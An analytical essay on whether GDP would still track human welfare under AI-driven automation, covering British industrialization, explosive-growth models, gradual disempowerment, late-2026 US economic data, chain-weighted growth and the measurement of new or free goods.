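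Higher output did not automatically make British towns healthier. Growth made it easier to find money for public health, but town governments had to decide to spend it. Szreter and Mooney attribute the improvement in health to public health measures that began in earnest in the late 1860s. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline*, find that urban health improved alongside large increases in public spending on water and sanitation. Davenport also attributes a substantial share of the improvement to the decline of scarlet fever.

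### The precedent for AI

Industrialization is a precedent for output ceasing to track welfare, but not for this happening because people targeted output. GDP did not yet exist, and no government steered by a measure of national output, though some of the harm did follow from factory owners' pursuit of profit. Technology and the growth of towns moved the economy into new conditions, which is the second of the two routes out of the validated range. The income figures mostly misled later historians, who reconstructed them and expected health to have improved at the same time.

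Growth was also slow. Output per worker in Britain rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, while some AI researchers consider growth of world output above 30 per cent a year. Crafts concludes that economists must look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving technology sharply reducing workers' share of income. The British case still shows that output and welfare can separate without any extreme change in the economy, but it cannot show how much further they would separate if growth were much faster.

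An AI transition could start the way industrialisation did in Allen's account. In his model, technology that makes each worker more productive acts like adding workers, so capital becomes scarce and its owners gain first. AI systems that do people's work would add to the labour supply more literally, and the owners of scarce chips and power plants might earn high returns. Some occupations could also follow the handloom weavers, who prospered after spinning was mechanised but lost their living when machines took over weaving too.

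The recovery might not be repeated. British wages rose with investment because new machines and buildings needed workers. If AI systems could run the new equipment themselves, more capital might not raise wages, so Allen's remedy could fail. Crafts describes how new kinds of work appeared in Britain even as machines took over old ones. Lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families between 1798 and 1846. New kinds of work could employ people again, but only if people remained better or cheaper than AI at enough of it.

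Other causes of the nineteenth-century break have no obvious counterpart today. Most rich countries no longer have fast-growing populations, and AI does not require people to move to crowded towns without sewers. Governments also have far better statistics and can redistribute income on a scale Victorian Britain never attempted.

But better statistics might not be enough. England and Wales began civil registration of deaths in 1837, and the reformer Edwin Chadwick soon used differences in the average age at death between districts and occupations to argue for sanitary reform. Parliament passed a Public Health Act in 1848, but sustained improvement in the large towns began only in the 1870s, more than 20 years later. This partly supports Carl Shulman's view that people repair such damage when they can see it, though the repair was slow. The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought the pace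 of change could matter as much as its direction. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take less than 18 months to rise by 46 per cent, the increase Allen reports for 60 years. Institutions that needed decades to build sewers would then have very little time to respond.

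## How far beyond past experience could AI take an economy?

If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the average American would be richer than the average citizen of any country today within about two years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such growth is possible, mainly because they disagree about how much human work AI will be able to do. An economy could also move beyond past experience while growing at an ordinary rate, for example if wages shrank to a small share of total income. As of late 2026, American investment in computers is growing unusually fast, but total output and employment are still within their normal range.

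### The record so far

Income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Poorer countries can grow faster by adopting existing technology from elsewhere, but even China never sustained more than about 10 per cent. Over longer periods, growth in world output has sped up, from about 0.3 per cent a year in 1400 to 3 per cent in 1900.

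Income per head today, adjusted for differences in prices, ranges from roughly $1,000 a year in the poorest countries to roughly $150,000 in Luxembourg and Singapore. The United States is at about $85,000. The table shows how soon it would pass the top of that range at different growth rates, assuming a constant population.

| Annual growth (per cent) | Years to double | Multiple after 25 years | Years for the US to pass $150,000 |
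|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1.6 | 29 |
| 5 | 14 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 706 | 2.2 |

If growth is 30 per cent a year, the exact record for GDP per person makes little difference. Even if some small oil state once reached $250,000, the United States would pass that in about four years. A large economy would also move beyond past experience sooner than the table suggests. Commuters from neighbouring countries inflate Luxembourg's GDP per person, because they add to its output but not to its population.

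The richest countries already reach record output per person in most years. When growth is 2 per cent a year, each step is small, and researchers have decades to check whether higher output still goes with longer or happier lives. After 25 years of growth at 30 per cent a year, the average American income would be about $60 million. The lives of people who already earn that much are poor evidence about such a society, because these people can hire others who earn far less.

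### The case for explosive growth

Davidson explains the long acceleration with a feedback loop. New ideas, such as better farming methods, raised output. Higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do any job a person can do, firms could use their profits to build more AI workers, and the loop would start again.

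The same argument can be made about capital. Giving people more laptops eventually adds nothing to output, because nobody is left to use the extra ones. This limit disappears if the machines can also do their users' work. In many growth models, growth takes off once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. Allen's estimate for Britain in 1810 was about 0.2, so the economy that takes off in these models is very unlike the one that industrialized.

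Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the argument. In their first model, output is

Y = A × K^β,

where A is the level of technology and K is capital, which includes AI workers. Research raises A, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. They use an estimate that raising research effort by 1 per cent eventually raises A by about 0.32 per cent. If investment in research and capital both rise by 1 per cent, output therefore rises by about β + 0.32 per cent. When this sum is greater than 1, output grows by more than the investment did, which pays for still more investment, and growth keeps accelerating. This happens whenever β is above 0.68.

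Their second model has no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that society invests. They estimate c at about $15,000, by dividing a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs by the price of computer hardware. The condition then holds if society invests at least 20 per cent of its output, which many countries do.

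The result is very sensitive to c. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, society would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. If an AI worker needed a tenth as much, investing 4 per cent of output would be enough. Estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain by at least this much, and the model also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

Erdil and Besiroglu add a third argument, that automating many tasks within a short period could cause a large but possibly temporary jump in output. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Davidson gives a probability of more than 10 per cent in his main text and about 30 per cent in an appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against confidence in such numbers, because they depend on applying economic models to conditions in which no one has tested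 them. The forecasts therefore have the same weakness as the measures that explosive growth would disrupt. They are also forecasts of measured GDP, which might not show such growth even if it happened.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gets less dramatic results from similar ideas. It simulates the years 2025 to 2045 under two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work, and in "Agent World" it can replace them and copy itself. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, at about 4 to 6 per cent, and by 2045 its economy is three to four times as large. A few simulations with extreme growth raise the average difference in growth rates, and the median difference is 2.6 points. These figures leave out the costs of the transition and assume the AI systems are safe.

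### The case against

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is much lower. As Sytsma reports it, AI would add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade, making the economy at most about 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the gap between forecasts to different assumptions about the technology. The low estimates assume AI about as capable as GPT-4, a model from 2023, and slow adoption by firms, while the high ones assume that AI will match people at nearly everything. So the low estimates are not really evidence against explosive growth from more capable AI, though they may still be right about the next few years.

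The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the growth models, whose results depend heavily on the returns to investment. Growth eventually slows if returns diminish even slightly overall, and output accelerates towards infinity if they increase even slightly. The essay cites evidence that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over the same period to maintain its growth.

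Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.32 already reflects this decline. Doubling research effort every 13 years raises it by about 5.5 per cent a year. At 0.32, that improves technology by about 1.8 per cent a year, close to the historical rate of growth. But 30 per cent growth from technology alone would require research effort to more than double every year. The essay predicts that the 0.32 will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Nobody has observed research growing that quickly, so past data cannot show whether this would happen.

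Tasks that AI cannot do might also hold growth back. Suppose every product takes nine hours of work that machines could do and one hour that only a person can do. Automating the nine hours would raise output per hour of human work at most tenfold. Growth of 30 per cent a year would reach that limit in about nine years. A person might still be needed because the work is hard to automate, or because customers want a human carer or teacher. Regulation, energy supplies and slow physical experiments could also limit growth. Davidson thinks it less likely than not that any such bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

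The bottleneck argument is stronger against decades of explosive growth than against a short burst. A burst that raised output tenfold would still take a rich country far beyond the highest incomes on record. The Foundation for American Innovation essay itself predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the rate settles. Even growth of 5 per cent a year would take the United States past today's richest countries in about 12 years.

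Businesses may also be slow to make use of AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Executives may be poor judges of future technology, but if they are roughly right, explosive growth will not begin in the 2020s.

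### Gradual disempowerment

An economy could move beyond past experience without growing unusually fast if people stopped being its main workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many small steps, with no AI system trying to seize power. Wages and other payments for work have been about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. On this account, these two facts explain much of why the economy gives people what they want. Firms need workers and must pay them, and people spend that money on things they value.

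People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes. Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for human work has mattered more, and that it is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do others. If AI could do those too, workers would lose their main source of income and much of their influence.

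Competition would make this hard to resist. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to rivals whose AI systems decided faster and more cheaply. Employers can copy AI workers rather than wait years for people to be trained, and they pay no minimum wage or social security for software. Firms and students might also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the replacement happen sooner.

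Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states and culture. Governments have had a reason to educate people and extend political rights because they depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. Beliefs and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep harmful ones in circulation. Each change could also make the others worse, for example if AI companies used their profits to influence the laws that might restrain them.

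The milder outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy as more and more output goes to running and building AI systems. Suppose that output grew 700-fold and the share that households spend fell from 70 to 7 per cent. Households would consume about 70 times as much as before but direct only a small part of economic activity. The more severe outcome could be absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities such as food and housing because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be nearly free.

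Early signs might be misleading, because wages could rise until shortly before they collapse. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI raises wages at first by making the remaining human work more valuable, but wages then collapse before automation is complete.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay, published more than a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes that such an economy could work, because production needs consumers. If owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, output would outgrow consumption, profits would collapse and the investments would prove worthless, like unoccupied Chinese apartment blocks. The essay also points out that automation has usually raised pay in the jobs that remain. Machines have long been able to pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn several times the average Indian wage because their customers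 are rich enough to pay for service from a person.

The point about consumption is persuasive if people remain the only final buyers, but weaker if AI systems come to control their own money or governments keep buying computing power for military reasons. Either could keep such an economy running without household demand. The barista's wage also depends on customers with money to spend. If most people lost their earnings, those customers would have to be owners of capital or people living on government payments.

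Redistribution is probably the more important reply. Voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still had the power to do so, much as Carl Shulman expects people with well-aligned AI to repair other kinds of damage. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people wealthy, but doubt that governments would keep paying once they no longer needed their citizens. This is a political claim that economic data cannot settle. States that live on oil revenue vary in how generously they pay their citizens.

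### The position in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government first estimated 3.4 per cent, then raised the figure partly because businesses had invested more in AI and software. Growth was 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter and 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. A rate of 4.3 per cent is high for a rich country but not unusual for a single quarter. The economy grew at 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025.

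Investment looks more unusual. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment outside housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent in the government's first estimate, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Davidson doubts that explosive growth is close partly because no large sector is growing at 30 per cent, so this figure might count as an early sign. But it covers only one quarter, and it measures firms' spending on computers, not what the computers produce. Many of the chips were also imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP.

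There is some evidence that computing is competing with households for resources, one of the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent, and Rainey says data centres squeezed out home building. The Associated Press report *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates instead, and notes that housing investment had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. Consumer spending grew at 3.8 per cent in the same estimate, so households were still driving the economy.

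Employment figures show no clear sign of mass automation. U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent, and employers had added 144,000 jobs in October, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Edges Modestly Lower In November* (2026). One weak month could have many causes, and totals like these could also hide losses in particular occupations, as British averages once hid the ruin of the handloom weavers.

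The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses shows that AI use is growing but far from universal. About 22 per cent of firms used AI in July 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts figures from October, when the share was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent among those with 20 to 49. These shares count a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has automated most of its work. They also can't be compared with figures from before November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any part of the business.

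## Would GDP still track welfare in an automated economy?

GDP might not track welfare in an automated economy, even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly. They calculate GDP growth as an average over all goods, weighted by spending, and this average matches welfare gains only under conditions that no real economy meets. GDP has still been a useful guide, partly because incomes differ so much between countries and between centuries. Automation could change what people buy far more than anything in those comparisons, and GDP could then understate or overstate how much better off people had become.

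### Why economists trust GDP

When the economist Simon Kuznets estimated national income, a close relative of GDP, for the US Senate during the Great Depression, he warned against treating it as a measure of welfare. He directed the work behind the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). Policy Research in Macroeconomics' essay *GDP* quotes his complaint that users read their own notions of welfare into the figure, whatever the statisticians had assumed. People commonly inferred that a nation with twice the income of another was twice as well off, but Kuznets said this could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

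Later comparisons between countries still gave economists reason to use GDP as a guide to welfare. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagined someone who must live as a random resident of some country, with its risks of early death, its working hours and its inequality. They measured the country's welfare as the share of American consumption that would make life in the United States equally attractive to that person. Welfare and GDP per person had a correlation of 0.98 (on a logarithmic scale) across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, and 0.96 across 152 countries with rougher data. Growth in welfare and growth in GDP had a correlation of 0.97 across nine countries.

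Some countries were nevertheless far from the pattern. The table gives figures for 2007, with the United States at 100.

| Country | GDP per person | Welfare | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70 | 92 | Longer lives, more leisure, less inequality |
| Norway | 113 | 81 | Low consumption, because it saved much of its oil income |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | Low consumption, long working hours |
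| South Africa | 17 | 5 | Early deaths from AIDS, high inequality |
| Botswana | 25 | 4 | Early deaths from AIDS, low consumption, high inequality |

In the 13-country sample, the median gap between welfare and GDP was about 35 per cent. The two measures can still have a correlation of 0.98 because the richest country's income was more than 64 times the poorest's, and a gap of about a third is small compared with that range.

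The difference between income and welfare matters much more among rich countries, where an automated economy would probably begin. Among the nine countries in Jones and Klenow's selection with at least 70 per cent of American income, the correlation between income and welfare is slightly negative, at about −0.3. This is weak evidence, because the selection includes several countries that stand out as exceptions, but it is a reason not to be confident that the worldwide pattern continues at higher incomes.

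Some of the correlation between GDP and the welfare measure is also built in, because consumption is a large part of GDP and the main component of the welfare measure. The measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and it applies one set of preferences to every country.

### How statisticians calculate growth

Real GDP growth is a weighted average. If everything a country produces is consumed at once, it is

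g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and sᵢ is its current share of spending. A good that takes 20 per cent of spending therefore adds 0.2 per cent to GDP when its quantity rises by 1 per cent. Economists call this chain-weighting, because they link each year's growth to the next and update the shares as they go.

Fixed shares from an earlier year would give worse results. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, output would be enormous, but the only benefit would be free juice for people near a beach. Chain-weighting avoids this error because spending on juice falls to almost nothing once it is free.

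Chain-weighted growth equals growth in utility, a number that ranks how much people prefer one set of purchases to another, if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic when rich and poor divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. A utility function U that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles can then represent everyone's preferences. The argument has three steps:

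1. Shoppers adjust what they buy until the price of each good is proportional to the utility of one more unit of it, written Uᵢ. With xᵢ for the quantity of good i, its share of spending is sᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / (U₁x₁ + … + Uₙxₙ).
2. For a function that doubles in this way, a theorem of Euler's shows that the sum in brackets equals U.
3. If the quantity of good i grows by a small proportion gᵢ, utility rises by Uᵢxᵢgᵢ. As a proportion of U this is sᵢgᵢ, and adding up over all goods gives exactly the formula for g.

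Under these conditions, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of GDP either. If one good becomes more abundant this year and another next year, GDP reaches the same level as it would if the order were reversed.

Real preferences are not like this, since a billionaire spends a smaller share of income on food than a hungry person does. When spending shares shift as people get richer, GDP growth need not equal the growth of anyone's utility, and the final level of GDP can depend on the order in which goods became available.

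Trammell distinguishes this problem from more familiar complaints about GDP, such as that it leaves out housework, free software and clean air. Statisticians could in principle fix those omissions by estimating what people would pay for the missing items. But better data cannot fix chain-weighting when preferences are not homothetic, because the single quantity it is supposed to measure does not exist.

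### Food and string quartets

Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and once it is established, the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. Trammell assumes that people can get only a limited amount of utility from either good. As food becomes plentiful, an extra meal is worth very little, so food becomes cheap and people spend most of their money on music. GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent, although everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

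The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect can be. It assumes that x units of either good give utility x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 1 and is a simple case of the function Trammell uses. People start with one unit of each good.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Quartets' share of spending | GDP growth | Utility from both | Utility from food alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
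| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 76% | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2.7 | 96% | 1.1% | 1.72 | 0.99 |

Over the century, GDP rises about 7-fold in the economy with music and about 131-fold in an economy that never invented the quartet. People in the second economy are nevertheless worse off throughout.

GDP can understate or overstate welfare even in this small model. The economy with music grows by only 1.1 per cent, so it looks sluggish beside a poorer one. In the economy with only food, GDP rises more than 11-fold between years 50 and 100, while utility rises only from 0.92 to 0.99.

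GDP also depends on the order of events. If the economy invents quartets and later loses them, people end up with the same food they would have had anyway. But GDP is lower than if quartets had never existed, because music slowed GDP growth for years and its loss then counted as a further fall.

### Automation followed by slow growth

In 2025 Trammell gave a starker example, in which growth slows after machines take over all production. Utility is

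U = log x + y,

where x is the quantity of an old good and y the quantity of a new one. One more unit of the new good always adds 1 to utility, while one more unit of the old good adds 1/x. Only the old good exists at first. Its quantity grows by 2 per cent a year and reaches 1 in year 0. An advance in technology then automates all production and makes the new good possible.

The two goods cost the same, and productivity in both grows by 30 per cent a year for the next 14 years. People keep buying one unit of the old good, because a second would add less to utility than a unit of the new one. By year 14 the economy can produce about 67 units in total, so people buy 1 old and 66 new.

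After year 14, productivity in the old good grows by 100 per cent a year, while productivity in the new good stops growing. The old good's price falls as fast as people buy more of it, so it stays at 1/67 of spending. GDP therefore grows by 100/67 per cent a year, about 1.5 per cent, which is slower than before automation.

These figures depend on continuous compounding, where 30 per cent growth multiplies output by about 1.35 each year. If output were multiplied by 1.3 instead, the economy would produce only 39 units by year 14, and GDP would then grow at about 2.5 per cent.

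Without the new good, GDP growth would be 30 per cent until year 14 and 100 per cent after that. By year 24, GDP would be about 22,000 times its year-14 level, compared with 1.16 times in the economy with the new good. Yet utility would be about 14, compared with 76 in the economy with the new good.

The example has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, GDP grows by 30 per cent a year for 14 years before it slows, so anyone watching it would notice the transformation. Second, the slowdown follows from the assumption that productivity in the new good stops growing, and Trammell does not derive that assumption from anything about automation.

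A later model has no such halt. Trammell compares it to the market for books. Anyone can now open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so in a sense production of old stories has already exploded, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. The model has an endless series of goods. Productivity in each good grows faster and faster until the good is free in unlimited quantities, but by then people have moved their spending to goods at an earlier stage of this process. GDP grows at a constant rate forever, even though the output of every good eventually explodes. Trammell suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since the demographic transition.

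### Comparisons between technology paths

GDP could match prosperity closely in every comparison economists have been able to make and still mislead them about the future. Trammell argues this with a list of possible goods, each growing more slowly than the last. Food grows by 5 per cent a year, string quartets by 5/2 per cent, haircuts by 5/3 per cent, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, GDP growth eventually settles at 5/n per cent a year. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers that eventual rate.

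An economist in this world would still find all the usual evidence that GDP tracks welfare. Countries with higher GDP could afford more of the goods available, so their people would live better. Bad harvests and recessions would lower both GDP and prosperity. Over centuries both would rise, as people produced more of the old goods and invented new ones. But GDP would fail as a guide to welfare when comparing two possible futures with different numbers of inventions, and the economist could never observe both because only one of them happens.

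Economists have checked GDP against welfare across countries and over time, but not across technology paths, the different courses that technology could take from a given starting point. Comparing existing countries is a poor substitute, because they share much of the same technology and differ mostly in how much they can afford. A government that chooses between AI policies by their forecast effect on growth is comparing technology paths, so it is relying on GDP for a kind of comparison that nobody has tested.

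Such a government would also be optimizing GDP. In Trammell's scenario of declining growth rates, a policy of always choosing the fastest GDP growth would put all research into food, which is the worst path available. No real government controls technology so completely, but the example shows how pursuing growth could favour the paths on which GDP most overstates the gains.

### Baumol's cost disease

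An economist might reply that none of this is new. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) itself labels the string-quartet example "Baumol cost disease", after the economist William Baumol. Some work, such as live music, takes about as much labour as it ever did, while other industries become more productive. Goods that depend on such work become relatively expensive, take a growing share of spending and hold down average growth.

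Trammell's examples of Baumol's idea do not depend on work that only people can do, which is where economists debating AI usually apply it. Machines could play the quartets, and GDP growth would still slow as long as productivity in new goods rose slowly and people wanted those goods more than additional food. The problem could therefore remain under full automation, even if sceptics are right that little work requires people.

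Trammell suggests two reasons why productivity in new goods would rise slowly even when machines do everything. Research effort has to spread over more goods, so each improves more slowly. Producers may also improve slowly at first if they learn mainly by producing, because they make only a few units while a good is new and expensive. Both reasons are plausible, but either could be weak in an economy where the number of researchers could multiply. Many recent products, such as semiconductors, have also improved much faster than old ones like musical performances, and new goods of that kind would raise GDP growth.

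Another objection is that if AI only sped up the production of goods people were going to buy anyway, GDP growth would rise, unless slow-growing goods happened to dominate household budgets at the same time. Trammell replies that no coincidence is needed, because the technology that automated existing production would also make new products possible. In 2025, however, he said he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the general speedup.

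If growth slows because people have moved their spending to better things, GDP is a misleading measure of welfare, whatever the effect is called and whether or not Baumol anticipated it.

### The historical record

GDP's defenders can point to its record through earlier waves of new technology. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, notes that richer countries have longer life expectancy, lower infant mortality, more leisure and higher reported life satisfaction. GDP also matches the Human Development Index, which some people proposed as its replacement. Similar patterns appear within countries. A study of European regions between 2008 and 2019 linked higher GDP per person to longer lives.

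This record deserves some weight because antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived over the past century, and any of them could have broken the link between GDP and welfare if it were fragile. GDP and welfare have both risen over most long periods, with exceptions such as the long stagnation of British life expectancy in the nineteenth century. Some of the agreement between GDP and the Human Development Index is automatic, though, because the index includes income. The comparisons are also all between places or between years, so the same record would appear in Trammell's world of declining growth rates, where faster growth always means a worse future.

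The Cato Institute adds that when GDP does err, it understates progress. Its article cites Trammell and Jones, who infer changes in living standards from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. By this method, Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a conventional calculation based on consumption shows it roughly doubling. But the article omits how sensitive the result is to the assumed interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility fell by more than half. The direction of GDP's past error is therefore less settled than the article suggests, and it could change in an automated economy.

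### Self-replicating robots

The simplest case for rapid GDP growth after automation is that robots could build more robots. If there are K robots and each can produce A robots a year, or other goods of equal value, output is A × K. If society uses a share s of output to build new robots, their number and total output both grow at the rate

g = s × A.

Trammell uses biology to suggest how large A could become. Some intelligent animals, such as octopuses, can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year when they have enough resources. If robots could do the same and society reinvested 20 per cent of output, GDP would grow by 5 million per cent a year. Trammell also considers the argument that machines working 100 times as fast as people might fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten.

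He finds both arguments strong but not conclusive. The calculation for robots assumes that the goods people spend money on multiply as fast as the robots do. If people shifted their spending to goods whose production grew more slowly, GDP would grow more slowly too. Some discoveries may have to come one after another, which would limit the benefit of speed. Machines could also steer technology towards more new goods and slower measured growth.

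Even if robots made GDP grow explosively, GDP might not track welfare. Singapore's welfare was about half its GDP, largely because it consumed just 43 per cent of what it produced. An economy that grew by reinvesting in robots might consume a far smaller share, and its GDP would count every new robot whether or not people gained from it.

Measured growth could also rise because people had lost something. Trammell points out that natural beaches might one day take up much of people's spending, since nobody can produce more of them, which would slow GDP growth. If a government banned renting beaches, they would drop out of GDP and growth would speed up again, although people would be worse off.

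### Trammell's odds

Trammell thinks people will probably automate everything eventually. If they do, he considers a peak growth rate of 1 million to 10 million times today's a natural central guess. But he puts a quarter of the probability on a peak below 10 times today's rate and a quarter on a peak above a trillion times. One reason for this wide range is that nobody knows how people would choose between larger quantities of familiar goods and a greater variety of new ones after even 25 years of growth at 30 per cent.

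He also gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen tenfold. Candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, aspects of governance and the human touch. Together, these judgements give

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2,

or an even chance that growth never rises above 10 times its present rate. If the present rate is about 2 per cent, this means a peak of no more than 20 per cent a year, below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

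These are rough guesses by one economist, Trammell, who says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. His range is wide mainly because he doubts that growth accounting can be extended so far beyond historical experience. If he is even roughly right, we could not safely infer from moderate GDP growth that automation had changed little, or from explosive growth that people's lives had improved to match.

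## What do price and productivity statistics record when output is new or free?

Statisticians record what people spend on a new good but usually miss much of what they gain from its arrival, and they record almost nothing when a good is free. They mostly see spending and have to estimate how much of any change in spending comes from prices, whereas Trammell's examples assumed that they knew every price and quantity. AI makes that estimate harder because its products change quickly, many people use them without paying, and nobody has settled what counts as one unit of output.

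### From spending to real output

Statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index, which tracks the average price of a set of goods. Suppose spending on haircuts rises from 100 to 120 while their price rises by 10 per cent. Real output is then 120/1.1, or about 109, so it has grown by about 9 per cent. Productivity is real output per hour of work, so if the index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, measured productivity growth is about one point too low.

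Price collectors usually compare the same item's price in two successive months, which economists call the matched-model method. This works well for a product like tinned beans, but a new good has no price from the previous month. It can enter the comparison only in its second month, so the index omits whatever buyers gained when it first appeared. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices consumer software this way.

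The main alternative is a hedonic index. Statisticians estimate how prices depend on characteristics, such as a computer's speed and memory, and use the result to compare models of different quality. This helps when a familiar product improves, but it cannot estimate what a telephone would have cost before telephones existed.

### A new good with no earlier price

Suppose demand for a new good is

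p = 40 − 10q,

where q is the number of units people buy at price p. At a price of 10 they buy 3 units and spend 30. Their consumer surplus, the most they would have paid less what they did pay, is ½ × 3 × (40 − 10) = 45. If the seller gives the good away, people take 4 units and their surplus is ½ × 4 × 40 = 80.

| Price | Units | Recorded spending | Consumer surplus | Total value to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
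| 10 | 3 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Making the good free raises its total value from 75 to 80 and removes 30 from recorded spending. Buyers gain 35, of which 30 is money the seller no longer receives. The example leaves out the cost of supplying the good, which someone still has to cover, perhaps with advertising revenue or investors' money.

In principle, a price index can include a new good. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed treating the good as if it had already been on sale, at the lowest price at which nobody would buy it, which is 40 here. Its price then falls from 40 to 10 when it arrives. Multiplying that fall by the average of the old and new quantities gives ½ × (0 + 3) × 30 = 45, which equals the surplus.

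Nobody has observed how much people buy at prices near 40. A statistician may know that people buy 3 units at a price of 10, and roughly how many fewer they would buy at 11, but has to guess the rest of the demand curve. A straight line gives a surplus of 45. Another curve, on which each 1 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by a third of 1 per cent, has the same quantity and slope at a price of 10 but implies an infinite surplus, because demand shrinks too slowly as the price rises. A statistician with data only from prices around 10 cannot tell the two curves apart, just as one with welfare data only between 0 and 10 could not locate the peak at 100.

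### Light, telephones and the Boskin Commission

Past errors of this kind could be very large for a single good. Ordinary indices track the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity, but William Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculated the price of light itself. By his estimate, a thousand lumen-hours, slightly more light than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992, a fall of more than 300-fold. A conventional index for lighting would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period, overstating the price of light by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600, or about 3.6 per cent a year.

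Most of the gain came when people switched to a better source of light. Statisticians who follow the price of oil and then the price of electricity miss the drop in the price of light that comes with the switch. Nordhaus could measure this drop because light has a physical unit, the lumen, that applies to both a candle and a bulb. Few other goods have such a unit, so his result is better evidence that price statistics can contain large errors than of how large those errors usually are.

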